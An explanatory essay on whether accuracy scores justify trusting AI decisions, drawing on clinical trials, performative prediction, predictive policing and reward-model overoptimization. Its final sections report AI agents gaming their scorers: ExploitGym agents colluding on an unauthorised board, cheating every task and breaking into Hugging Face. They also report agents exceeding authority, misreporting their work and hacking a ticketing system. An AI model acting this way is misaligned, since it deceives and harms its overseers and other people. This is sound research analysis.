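Robert Wachter, a physician who expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI, accepts much of the essay. He agrees that AI, given a curated set of facts, will often make better diagnoses and treatment decisions, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to eventually learn to work out the essentials of a messy real case. He mainly disagrees about what else physicians bring to a visit and how long patients will keep valuing it. But he had also argued that physicians need to question patients, who usually don't know which details matter, and he cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary.

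*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who point out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's case. If the case notes described the worst headache of the patient's life, a participant might describe it to the AI as a bad headache, which a person who actually had that headache would be unlikely to do. This is a good criticism of the study, but it doesn't show how well real patients would describe their own symptoms.

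Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment. A physician, who could see the AI's recommendation, then saw the patient and made the final decision. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This evidence is much closer to their essay's claim than a simulation would be, because the AI gathered the facts itself.

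Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes the limits of the study. The visits took place in a virtual urgent care service and mostly involved simple respiratory and urinary complaints. In 21 percent of cases, the AI made no recommendation because its confidence was too low. Experienced physicians judged whether the recommendations were right knowing the source of each, which could have influenced them. As in the simulated consultations, success was measured by expert ratings and not by whether patients recovered.

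### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Hospitals have had a similar problem with their measures of quality, which cover structures (such as staffing), processes (such as whether a doctor ordered the right test) and outcomes (such as whether the patient recovered). Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that many studies cited in AI's favour measure processes. Doctors have learned from decades of work on quality improvement that doing better on a process does not always mean better care. Hospitals have adopted some process measures with little evidence that they help patients.

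Ranji's main example is a trial in Kenya that measured both, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Each patient saw one of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The researchers gave 52 randomly chosen officers an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which they could ignore.

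A panel of six family physicians rated a sample of 2,000 consultations. When officers had AI, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Part of this gain may be better writing, since officers could copy the AI's text into the record. The researchers found no clear difference in whether patients with fever got the right antibiotics or whether patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

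The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Staff telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of the panel reviewed each reported event. Neither the staff nor the reviewers knew which officers had the AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 percent).

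Those percentages seem to show that the AI did slightly worse, but after adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent *lower* with AI. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The direction can reverse because the clinics did not have equal shares of each group. One had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. A made-up example with two clinics shows the effect:

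| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 fail (3%) | 8 of 200 fail (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 fail (1%) | 12 of 800 fail (1.5%) |
| Both together | 26 of 1,000 fail (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 fail (2.0%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic where failure is more common.

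Ranji writes that the AI "did not affect" treatment failure, which is stronger than the evidence allows. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 percent. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible. The trial still supports Ranji's broader point, because anyone who looked only at the notes would have expected a clear improvement in patients' health.

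The trial does not refute the essay's claim about autonomous AI. It compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant, and no patient received care from AI alone. The assistant also used an older model than the best ones available when the essay appeared.

One result does fit the essay's account of people who ignore good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had given a red alert and rated its advice safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20 percent, and the panel considered their decision on whether to follow it unjustified in 72 percent. But the officers had seen the patients, while the panel judged from records. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study of stomach bleeding seemed to know things that were not in any record. It is unclear whether the Kenyan officers did too, and the panel's ratings cannot settle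 the question.

### The doctors' association and Emanuel's replies

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the essay's conclusion. In June 2026 its members had adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), an AMA framework published the same week as the essay, accepts that many tasks will change but lists five lasting responsibilities for physicians, including preserving trust and exercising clinical judgment. The AMA represents physicians, whose work is at stake, so it also has an interest in the answer.

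According to 凤凰网, John Whyte, its chief executive, said that some of the studies in the essay were only simulations, without the blinding expected of the best medical research, and that some contradicted its conclusions. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that he also said "simply performing a diagnostic test" is not the practice of medicine. Emanuel replied that he was forecasting four years ahead, by which time AI would be much better. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but even if AI improves, researchers would still need to show that the scores measure patients' health.

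Whyte's second objection does not specify what physicians add. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, are more specific in an article described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but want people to keep responsibility for treatment, which means weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk. This division follows the distinction between prediction and decision. Emanuel could answer that an AI can also ask patients what they want, and may do so more patiently than a busy doctor. Researchers would need to ask patients as well as experts to test whether the AI then chooses well.

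In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel also defends the essay's claim about oversight, arguing that as AI improves, a doctor who overrules it becomes more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. The arithmetic supports this. If an AI is right in 99.9 percent of 10,000 cases, it makes 10 mistakes. A doctor who corrects all 10 but wrongly changes 20 of the other 9,990 answers doubles the number of errors. But like the loan officer who stops one large fraud, the doctor would still be worth having if the 10 mistakes were far more serious than the 20.

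Emanuel and Baker-Butler also stress how often doctors make mistakes and cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Harm from existing care is a good reason not to wait for perfect evidence about AI. But Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, so we also lack good labels for measuring doctors' accuracy.

Both Emanuel and Ranji want studies of real patients. Emanuel blames the shortage of such studies on unsettled rules about approval, payment and liability, but the number of patients needed is another obstacle. The Kenyan researchers aimed for 9,000 patients so they could detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 percent. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent would take more than 40,000. For deaths and hospital admissions, which were rarer still, advisers to the trial estimated that detecting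 even a modest difference would take more than 100,000. A trial of AI alone could start with a narrower task, such as adjusting insulin, and follow patients long enough to count the complications that good dosing is meant to prevent.

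## When decisions change the outcomes used to score them

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge him a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make him more likely to default. If he defaults, the forecast looks accurate partly because it helped cause the default. Effects like this one can make the fifth claim in the argument from accuracy false, namely that a system's score stays valid once the system acts.

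In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the bank's problem to introduce performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the outcomes used to score it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey with the same title, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts could not be reliable because people would react to any forecast with enough authority. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one possible forecast will still come true after it is published, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

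### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of records and outcomes that results when people use that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

Here *Z* is one person's record and outcome, and ℓ is the prediction error for that person, such as the squared error in the Brier score. An ordinary accuracy test draws *Z* from older data, collected when people were using a different model or none.

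Deploying a model θ produces data D(θ). The model is stable if no other model would have a lower average error on that data. It is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data its own deployment produces.

Suppose a bank has many applicants with identical records, 6 percent of whom would default at its lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. If the bank predicts *p*, the actual rate is

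*R*(*p*) = 0.06 + 0.5*p*

The bank starts by charging everyone the lowest interest rate, and 6 percent of borrowers default. It retrains its model to predict 6 percent, raises its interest rate to match, and sees 9 percent default. With further rounds, the default rate rises to 10.5 percent, then 11.25 percent, and settles at 12 percent. The model is then stable because its prediction matches the default rate. Its average squared error is 0.1056.

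If the bank instead predicted no risk and charged the lowest rate, 6 percent would default and the average squared error would be 0.06, which makes this the optimal model here. But the bank could not discover this from its existing records, in which 12 percent of borrowers default. On those records, predicting zero has an average squared error of 0.12, which is worse than the stable model's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces never provide evidence against it.

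They conclude that a forecaster can predict well in two ways, by learning the patterns in current data or by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Steering helps the borrowers in this example, but it won't necessarily help people in other cases. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes a case in which outcomes follow the forecast almost exactly. A forecast of 0 percent makes the event happen 1 percent of the time, and a forecast of 100 percent makes it happen 99 percent of the time. Both forecasts have an average squared error of 0.01. If the event is a company going bankrupt, a forecaster could get the same excellent score by saving nearly every company or by ruining nearly every one.

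In the same case, a forecaster who always gave a probability of about 50 percent would be right about the overall rate, because the event would then happen about half the time. No test of whether the forecasts match the outcomes would find a problem, even though the forecasts would be useless for telling one company from another. Perdomo warns that someone looking only at such data might think the forecaster had no influence and was "just a great predictor".

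### When repeated retraining settles down

Companies often respond to changing data by retraining their models, as the bank did. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the model will settle at a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the error must rise as the model moves away from the best fit. The smoothness constant β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the model changes.

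Retraining settles down if people react weakly enough to changes in the model. Each round moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the previous round did, so the moves keep shrinking if εβ/γ is below 1. For the bank, ε is 0.5 and β equals γ, so each move is half the size of the last.

If people react more strongly, retraining may never produce a stable forecast. Suppose all drivers avoid a bridge when an app gives at least a 50 percent chance of a traffic jam there, and all of them take the bridge otherwise. If the app predicts a jam, the bridge is empty. The app's developers retrain it on that day's traffic, it predicts a clear bridge, and the next day everyone is stuck. The forecast is wrong every day, and retraining on more data of the same kind does not help.

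We cannot tell from the condition whether the stable point is good for borrowers or drivers. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close when people react only weakly, but both terms are defined by prediction error.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

A medical forecast can become more accurate because doctors act on it in ways that make patients worse off. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts who will survive six months, and treats only patients with a good forecast. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients with them get poor forecasts. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital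 stops giving it to the patients who benefit most.

In a made-up example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. The model predicts survival for the first group and death for the second, so it is right about the 70 who survive in the first group and the 60 who die in the second, or 130 patients in all. If the hospital instead withholds radiotherapy from the second group, only 20 of them survive, and the model is right about 70 + 80 = 150 patients. Its accuracy rises from 65 to 75 percent because 20 more patients die.

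A useful warning can instead lower a model's measured accuracy. Suppose another model rates 100 people at high risk of a heart attack and 100 at low risk. Without treatment, 60 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have a heart attack, so the model would be right about 60 + 90 = 150 people. If doctors give preventive drugs to everyone in the high-risk group and only 15 of them have a heart attack, the model is right about 15 + 90 = 105 people.

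| Model | Correct forecasts before use | Correct forecasts after use | Bad outcomes before use | Bad outcomes after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | 130 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 90 deaths | 110 deaths |
| Heart attacks | 150 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 70 heart attacks | 25 heart attacks |

A hospital that judged the two models by their accuracy would choose the one that causes deaths over the one that prevents them. Epidemic forecasts have the same problem. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that leads a government to take drastic action against a disease, and then looks wrong because the action worked.

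Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would suggest a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 percent chance of survival and only 20 percent survived. But if the hospital retrained the model on its new records, the model would correctly predict 20 percent and the mismatch would disappear, while the hospital would still withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that makes no difference to the outcome.

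The paper's proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, harmful models kept or improved their scores even when treatment effects were not extreme. The paper also cites a similar real practice, in which doctors use forecasts such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer who are likely to do badly. This practice may be sensible, but poor survival among untreated patients cannot show that it is.

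Doctors can make this mistake without an algorithm. If they withdraw treatment because they think it is futile, the patient's death seems to prove them right. But a fixed rule may make the mistake last longer. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not notice, because none of them would receive it.

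### Predictive policing

Police records depend on where officers go, so software that directs patrols affects the data it later learns from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol records five offences a day wherever it is. The records begin with 51 offences in the north and 50 in the south. If the software always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, after 30 days the records will show 201 offences in the north and still 50 in the south. The software's forecast that police would record more crime in the north will have been right every day.

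In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign et al. (2017) use a mathematical model of this process to prove that the software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. They also show how to correct the software's input data so that it learns the true rates. In the example, the police could send some patrols to each district and compare offences per patrol, which would be the same in both.

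The loop can make existing inequality worse. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes an analysis that found PredPol, a popular policing program, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. More patrols there would lead to more arrests, which would then become training data.

This research explains how a loop can arise, but it does not measure how much one has changed policing in a particular city. The effect could vary a lot in size, because patrols may also deter crime. If they do, patrols sent where crime is forecast prevent some offences, which makes the forecast less accurate, but also lead to more offences being recorded, which makes it look more accurate. A city with only arrest counts cannot separate these two effects.

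### Wisconsin's dropout scores

The Wisconsin education department ran a system that estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time and gave schools the scores. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The system used more than 40 facts, such as test scores and family income, and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. The department advised schools to help the high-risk students first.

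The system ranked students well. Among about 215,000 students, nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. If one student graduated on time and another did not, the system gave the first a better score 80 percent of the time.

But the department wanted its warnings to prevent the outcomes they predicted. If the high-risk label brought students help that worked, more of them would graduate, and the label would become a worse predictor. The researchers therefore also had to find out how the label itself affected students.

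They used the department's cut-off for assigning labels. The department added a small margin of error, usually about 0.03, to each student's score and labelled the student high-risk if the total was below 0.785. Students just below and just above the cut-off were nearly identical except for the label, so a sudden jump in graduation rates there would be an effect of the label. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

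Compared with the moderate-risk label, the high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. However, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. The state had hundreds of thousands of students, but only 1,888 were close enough to the cutoff between the two labels for this estimate. The researchers would have needed about four times as many to halve the width of the interval.

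Students also graduated far more often than their scores implied, probably mostly because the scores were poorly calibrated. For example, among White students with a score of about 0.35, around 80 percent graduated on time. That 45-point gap is much larger than any effect of the label that the study found plausible, so it doesn't prove that the warnings worked.

The system may have helped little because schools did not know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what help schools gave in response to the system while it was running, from 2012 to 2023. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the help failed or students never received it.

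Better predictions about individual students may also have been unnecessary. A tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools, and Perdomo and colleagues calculate that the state could have chosen students for help just as well using only facts about their schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

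### Systems that many people use

How far a system can shape outcomes depends on how widely it is used. If one small bank refuses a business a loan, the owner can go to another bank. If every bank uses the same model, a business with a poor score could go bankrupt because no bank will lend to it, and the banks would then count the score as a correct forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this influence called performative power, which is the average amount by which a company could change people's data or behaviour by changing its algorithm. In one online experiment, moving the top search result down the page cut its traffic by as much as 66 percent. They combine this result with some assumptions about Google's share of visits to a shopping site, and estimate that Google could influence at least 30 percent of the site's traffic. In a simple economic model, two firms that offer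 identical services have no performative power, because users can switch. Being able to switch would not help users much if both firms bought their predictions from the same AI company.

A company may cite years of good forecasts as a reason to let its system decide alone. If the system was in wide use during those years, its record could be good because it predicted well or because people's reactions to its predictions made them come true. An AI agent can also change outcomes through its own actions, and it might learn to do so deliberately.

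Human decisions also shape outcomes, but people decide differently from each other, which helps researchers detect their mistakes. The studies of bail decisions relied on some judges being more lenient than others. If every court followed one algorithm, defendants with the same record would get the same decision, and researchers would lose this evidence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a similar point about hospitals, where cases that doctors decided without an AI forecast could help show what effect the forecasts have. Such cases become rarer as more hospitals adopt AI.

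### How to tell predicting from shaping

The most direct test is to have the system make a forecast for everyone but hide the forecasts for a randomly chosen group from decision-makers. In the radiotherapy example, 110 of 200 patients in the hidden group would survive, and the model's forecasts would be correct for 130 of the 200. Among 200 patients whose forecasts were shown, 90 would survive and the forecasts would be correct for 150. The hospital would learn how accurate the model is when it doesn't influence treatment, and that fewer patients survive when it does.

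Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing caregivers, rather than patients, to use the model. If patients were randomized, a doctor who saw forecasts for some of them might also start to treat similar patients without forecasts differently. The Kenyan researchers also randomized caregivers in the study of their AI assistant.

If the system works, going without it can harm the held-out group. In the heart attack example, every 200 people in that group would suffer 45 heart attacks that the warnings would have prevented. A hospital should run such a test only while it has real doubt about the benefit. It should also start the test early, before doctors have relied on AI for years. If they have lost their skills by then, held-out patients may get worse care than they would have had before AI arrived, and the system will look better than it is.

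With a staggered roll-out, everyone gets the system eventually. A bank could introduce it in ten branches each month, choose the order at random, and compare the branches that have it with those still waiting. This is fairer than a permanent held-out group and better than comparing one year with the next, because the economy may have changed between them. But it delays the benefits of a good system, and it can't reveal harms that take longer to appear than the roll-out lasts.

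Randomising the cut-off affects only borderline cases. The bank could use a cut-off of 12 percent for some applicants and 16 percent for others, and Wisconsin could have varied its cut-off between schools. Few people would lose much, because nobody knows which side of the cut-off is better for them. However, the results would apply only to people near the cut-off, so they would not show how the label affects a student with a very low score.

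All of these tests depend on decisions that a person's record doesn't fully determine. If a model always gives the same score to people with the same record, researchers never see how those people would do with a different score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that companies must store the model's predictions, which is cheap but easy to neglect.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that people can run before they have even trained a model. Decision-makers give each person a random prediction and act on it, and researchers check whether the two groups turn out differently. If the outcome occurs at a rate of α₀ in one group and α₁ in the other, the number of people needed in each group is about

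*N* = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

If one prediction leads to a default rate of 10 percent and the other to 15 percent, the bank needs about 340 people in each group. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, it needs about 7,200. With groups of these sizes, it would still miss the effect about half the time, so it should plan for roughly twice as many people. The researchers warn that small effects may be impossible to detect in practice, and that random predictions can be expensive or unethical. A doctor cannot give palliative care to a random half of her patients. The formula also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If it helps some people and harms others, the averages could be equal and the test would find no effect.

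Other researchers try to estimate how many people react to a prediction. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a navigation company whose app makes some drivers change their route. If *m* of the *n* drivers in a sample did so, *m*/*n* estimates the share of all drivers who react, and the company can use it to calculate a limit on its model's future error. But the company can count *m* only if it knows which drivers would have taken a different route without the app.

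Traffic is also a case where randomising individuals isn't enough. The jam comes from sending everyone over the same bridge, so a test would have to compare whole cities rather than individual drivers.

### Who can run these tests

Somebody must have the authority to test a system by withholding it from some people or varying its cut-off, even when its operators are sure it works. The operators usually have this authority but may have little reason to use it, because a test could show that part of their good record came from decisions that changed the outcomes. In Wisconsin, the department controlled the cut-off and the schools controlled the help, so a good test would have needed both to take part.

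Outsiders can sometimes run a test themselves. The researchers who measured the effect of search rankings used a browser extension to rearrange the results their participants saw. Patients and borrowers have no similar way to change the scores a hospital or bank gives them. A regulator could require such tests, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the monitoring plans of the American and European medicines agencies focus on predictive performance, a measure on which the harmful radiotherapy model would score well.

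These tests require some form of system audit, though they are not an argument for case review. The owners of the lending business could let their AI agent set interest rates for most customers and keep a random tenth on the old terms. They would have to choose that tenth and keep its records themselves. If they left this to the agent, it could put the customers most likely to default in the comparison group, making its own results look better than they were.

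## From predicting outcomes to pursuing a goal

An agent could pick its own comparison group to make its results look better, which a static predictor cannot do. A scoring model makes mistakes where its data are misleading, but it does not choose which applicants those mistakes affect. An agent chooses actions it expects to raise its score, so it tends to choose actions that the score overrates. The sixth claim in the argument from accuracy, that the tested system resembles the one to be trusted, has to hold despite this change from predicting to acting.

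### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose the agent that runs the lending business compares 100 advertising plans for next year. Each plan would earn $500,000, but nobody knows this. The errors in the agent's estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and they average out to zero, so the estimates are unbiased as a set. But the agent will carry out only the plan with the highest estimate. The highest of 100 such estimates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan will appear to be worth about $625,000 but will earn $500,000.

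The gap grows as the agent compares more plans. The agent overrates the plan it chooses by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000. A faster agent that compares more plans will therefore overrate its choice by more, even if each estimate is as accurate as before.

This does no harm by itself, since the owners get a plan as good as any other. If the plans differ in true value, searching helps. When those values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, the winning plan is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical plan, although it is estimated to be 3.5 better. Anyone who knows the size of the errors can correct for this by halving the estimated gain.

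Searching can do harm when the agent understands some plans much less well than others. Suppose 90 of the plans are familiar and would earn $500,000 each, and the agent's estimates for them are typically off by $25,000. The other 10 are new and would earn $450,000 each, and the estimates for them are typically off by $150,000. The best-looking familiar plan will seem worth about $560,000 and the best-looking new one about $680,000. The agent will choose a new plan more than nine times in ten, and the owners would earn more on average by picking a plan at random.

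A bank that lends to the applicants with the best scores also selects some applicants whose scores are too high. But it approves a large share of applicants, so this effect is weak, and it soon has thousands of loan outcomes that show how far off its forecasts were. The owners of the lending business, by contrast, see the result of only one plan.

### Goals that leave something out

In the advertising example, the agent pursues the owners' goal, and only the estimates are wrong. An objective is misspecified when it differs from what the people who set it want. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. The person didn't mention other people's seats because nobody thinks to mention them.

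*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when an incomplete goal leads to disaster. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the goal they give a system includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. In the paper's example, the designers of a website's recommendation system care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise the first two because those are the easiest to measure.

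Suppose the site starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being. Suppose also that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the system treats revenue and engagement alike, and diversity and well-being alike.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The system's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
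| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system improves the site by any standard. After the second row, its score keeps rising while the total value falls. As the score rises by its last 0.14 points, the total value drops by almost 2 points. A designer who tested the system only during the early stage would have good evidence that a higher score means a better site.

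The loss in this example is small because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome can be worse than any level you care to name if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In their notation, where *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 means that a state *s* is possible and *U*(*s*) is its value to people, the set

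{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every level *u*. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, since each further gain in revenue is worth less and costs more of something else. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. The result then holds for any choice of missing attributes and any method of optimising, including the best one.

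The proof concerns the limit in which the system never stops. A real lender has a finite number of customers, and the law limits how badly it can treat them. Capable agents may also fill in many of the gaps in an instruction themselves. The theorem shows that a better optimiser doesn't protect against an incomplete goal, but for these reasons it doesn't imply that a particular agent will cause a disaster.

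The result changes in a second version of the model, where the designers check the state of the world at regular intervals and can give the system a new goal or switch it off. They calculate the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is the value a small increase would add divided by the resources it would use. In the example, an attribute with *s* points has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). Sensitivity starts at 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to begin with the first pair. When all four reach 5 points, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the system. If they don't check until the third row, the sensitivities have swapped, and they should tell the system to raise diversity and well-being instead.

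Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure improves outcomes at every step under certain conditions. The system must not waste resources or change the world too much between checks. If it might destroy a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. People must also remain able to change the goal, a condition other researchers have studied in formal models of stopping a system.

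The system in this model optimises perfectly, so a person who overruled its individual steps could only lower its score. The people still improve the results because they know what the goal leaves out. A study that compared their accuracy with the system's would find that they contribute nothing. Their role is also much closer to a system audit than to case review, since they check the overall state from time to time and leave the steps to the system.

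The model assumes that people can see everything they care about, including what they could not write into the goal. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, give a reason to doubt this. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in ways its user had not expected, for example by exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. They then asked 73 experienced users about such failures. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Reddit posts cannot show how common the failures are, and users' opinions do not establish what people actually notice. But if the users are right, an owner who reads the agent's logs each month may miss the most serious problems.

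### How far to push a score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system can compute its score exactly, but companies that train chatbots usually have to estimate the score they use. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how much a company can train a chatbot this way before its answers get worse, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

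They could not ask people to rate every answer, so they used a large reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judgment. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against the imitations, and checked the results with the gold standard. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for answers that score well, the curve was

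*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *R* is the gain in true quality, and *d* measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and its training data. The curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, the gain peaks at 7.4 when *d* = 7.4 and falls to zero when *d* = 20. Whatever the constants are, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

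An accuracy test of the reward model would not reveal this, because the test would use ordinary answers. Training moves the chatbot towards unusual answers, including ones that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models started out better than smaller ones, but went wrong at about the same distance from their starting point and by about as much.

Since those experiments four years ago, researchers have extended the result and found ways to reduce the effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model did not solve the problem. Correcting for one known flaw, a preference for long answers, did not solve it either and may have made it worse.

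Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much feedback a company needs. They compare training to picking the best of many options from noisy comparisons, much like the advertising plans. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted distance from the original model (*d*² in the earlier formula), they show that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

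√min(log *M*, *K*)

Allowing more distance than log *M* brings no further gain and risks making the answers worse. The formula fitted their experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons and imitation reward models of three sizes. It also implies that a company that had collected 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the gain. Aouad and colleagues note that other researchers have reduced the damage by using cautious estimates or combining several reward models. A company can therefore stay near the peak, but it needs some independent measure of quality to find it.

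### Agents that work on the scorer

A chatbot in training drifts towards answers that the scorer overrates. An agent with access to a computer can also investigate the scorer or tamper with it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that people have found most known cases after the fact, in leading commercial systems that outsiders cannot easily experiment on.

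The largest known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they communicated on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

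About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept the cheats. METR's investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early accounts, such as The Decoder's, said they broke in to steal solutions.

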